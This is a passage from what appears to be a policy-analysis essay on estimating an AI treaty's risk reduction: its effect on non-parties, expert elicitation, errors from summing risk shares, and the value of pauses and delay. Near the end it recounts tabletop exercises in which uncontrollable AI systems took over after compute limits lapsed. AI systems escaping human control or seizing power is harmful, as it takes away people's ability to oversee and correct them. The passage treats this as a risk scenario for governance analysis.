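| Nuclear weapons outside the NPT | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.12 |

Nuclear weapons have the most weight because a training limit would also depend on controlling a scarce material input. Someone who expected campaigners' pressure to matter more than supply would give landmines more weight and get a higher average. The analyst should choose the cases before looking at the results. Otherwise, the list could favor treaties like the mine ban, which is famous because it seemed to work, and leave out little-known ones.

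The estimate of 0.12 for n is probably too high, because it includes changes that states might have made anyway. Von Stein's disputed estimates for the International Monetary Fund attributed 31% to 95% of a treaty's apparent effect on its members to selection. A discount of that size would reduce n to between 0.006 and 0.083. It may be the wrong discount for non-parties, but halving the estimate to 0.06 would not be extreme. The same doubt applies to e, so discounting only the indirect effects would make the direct ones look too reliable.

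Influence can also fade, as it seems to have done with landmines. If n starts at 0.06 and halves every five years, it will be about 0.02 after eight years. The relevant value is the one when the danger is greatest, which may be well after the treaty's early years. In the worked example, an n of 0.02 is worth only 0.016 percentage points. For some treaties the influence may grow at first, as companies adjust and more states join, so it would be wrong to assume a steady decline.

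Experts can estimate values that are missing from the historical record. An interviewer should describe one treaty and one list of members, then ask each expert for a low, middle and high value of n, allowing negative values from the start. Asking separately about suppliers, stigma and backlash would make it easier to see why the experts disagree. The interviewer should also include people who oppose the treaty.

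The experts' answers then have to be combined. Suppose five experts give values for n of −0.4, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The median is 0, but an expected value is calculated from the average, which is −0.04. The difference is due to the expert who answered −0.4, so it is worth publishing both figures and that expert's reasons.

Existing surveys address related questions but not this one. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. According to CFR, they disagreed on almost everything, and 43% thought that a binding international treaty would concentrate advanced AI capabilities. If they are right, fewer outsiders would be able to build dangerous systems, but the result doesn't show whether those that still could would be more or less careful.

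Analysts should report the final estimate with and without the indirect effects. For the worked example, an analyst could report a direct effect of 0.42 points and a range of 0.304 to 0.536 when v and n vary between −0.1 and 0.1, with any allowance for f stated separately. If a rival policy would reduce the risk by 0.5 points, the treaty is the better choice only if its influence on outsiders is clearly positive, and reporting both figures shows readers that the decision depends on this influence. If the rival policy would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points, the treaty is better across the whole range, and the analyst doesn't need to settle the value of n. Uncertainty about adoption may matter more than uncertainty about v or n. Moving a from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the direct effect from 0.21 to 0.63 points, a wider range than v and n produce together.

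### Where adding shares goes wrong

The formula divides the risk into shares and adds up the reductions, which is only approximate because two developers can't each destroy the world. If two non-party developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75%, not 10%. If a treaty then halves one developer's risk, the total falls to 7.375%. This drop of 2.375 points is slightly less than the 2.5 points removed from that developer's risk.

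The error is much larger when the risks are high. If two developers each pose a 50% risk, the total risk is 75%, and halving one developer's risk lowers the total by 12.5 percentage points. The formula assigns half of the 75% to each developer, so it estimates the treaty's effect at 18.75 points, 50% more than the true figure. The formula is therefore adequate for a total risk of around 10% but unsuitable for risks as high as those in Gan's model.

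The two developers' risks may also share a cause. If nobody knows how to control a certain kind of AI, every developer that builds it may fail in the same way. In the extreme case, where both 5% risks come from the same event, the total risk is only 5%, and making only one developer safe doesn't lower it. Sharing safety research with both would do more good than stopping either one.

Multiplying averages causes a different error, because governments are more likely to adopt a treaty when they think the danger is high. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one where R is 16% and the chance of adoption is 0.35, and another where R is 4% and the chance is 0.05. The averages are 10% and 0.2, as in the worked example, but the expected direct effect is 0.61 points rather than 0.42. This correction raises the treaty's estimated value only if governments' fears match the real danger. If they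 worry about the wrong systems, the correction could lower it.

Delay causes the most serious problem. Suppose a treaty leads a non-party to postpone a dangerous project from 2030 to 2034. For that project, n is 1 over a period that ends in 2033, because the treaty has removed all of the project's risk in that period, but n may be 0 over a period that ends in 2040. The delay has lasting value only if somebody uses the time to make the project safer or the non-party loses interest in it.

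*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates the value of time in a model of rapid AI progress. A pause allows safety research to continue, but it also prolongs exposure to whatever dangerous systems already exist. A one-month pause at the beginning raises the chance of survival by about 12% in relative terms, or by 29% if developers move their computing power from building new models into safety research. A later pause helps less, and one that starts after about month 16 increases the risk, because the existing systems are by then dangerous and little of the later risk remains to be reduced.

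Kokotajlo's organisation has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. He recalls that in roughly two of them, an agreement restricted computing power for several years while researchers made little progress on safety. A new administration then removed the limits, and AI systems that nobody could control took over. The players' assumptions shaped these outcomes, so they are weak evidence of what would happen, but they illustrate how a treaty could be obeyed for years without preventing an AI takeover.

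Gan estimates that after a two-year pause by both countries, the remaining risk is 7% if the first country to finish developing advanced AI ends the danger from the other, for example by using its systems to stop the other's project. The risk is 79% if the other country carries on until it finishes too. An analyst who credits a treaty with slowing non-parties therefore has to say what those states are likely to do when the slowdown ends.
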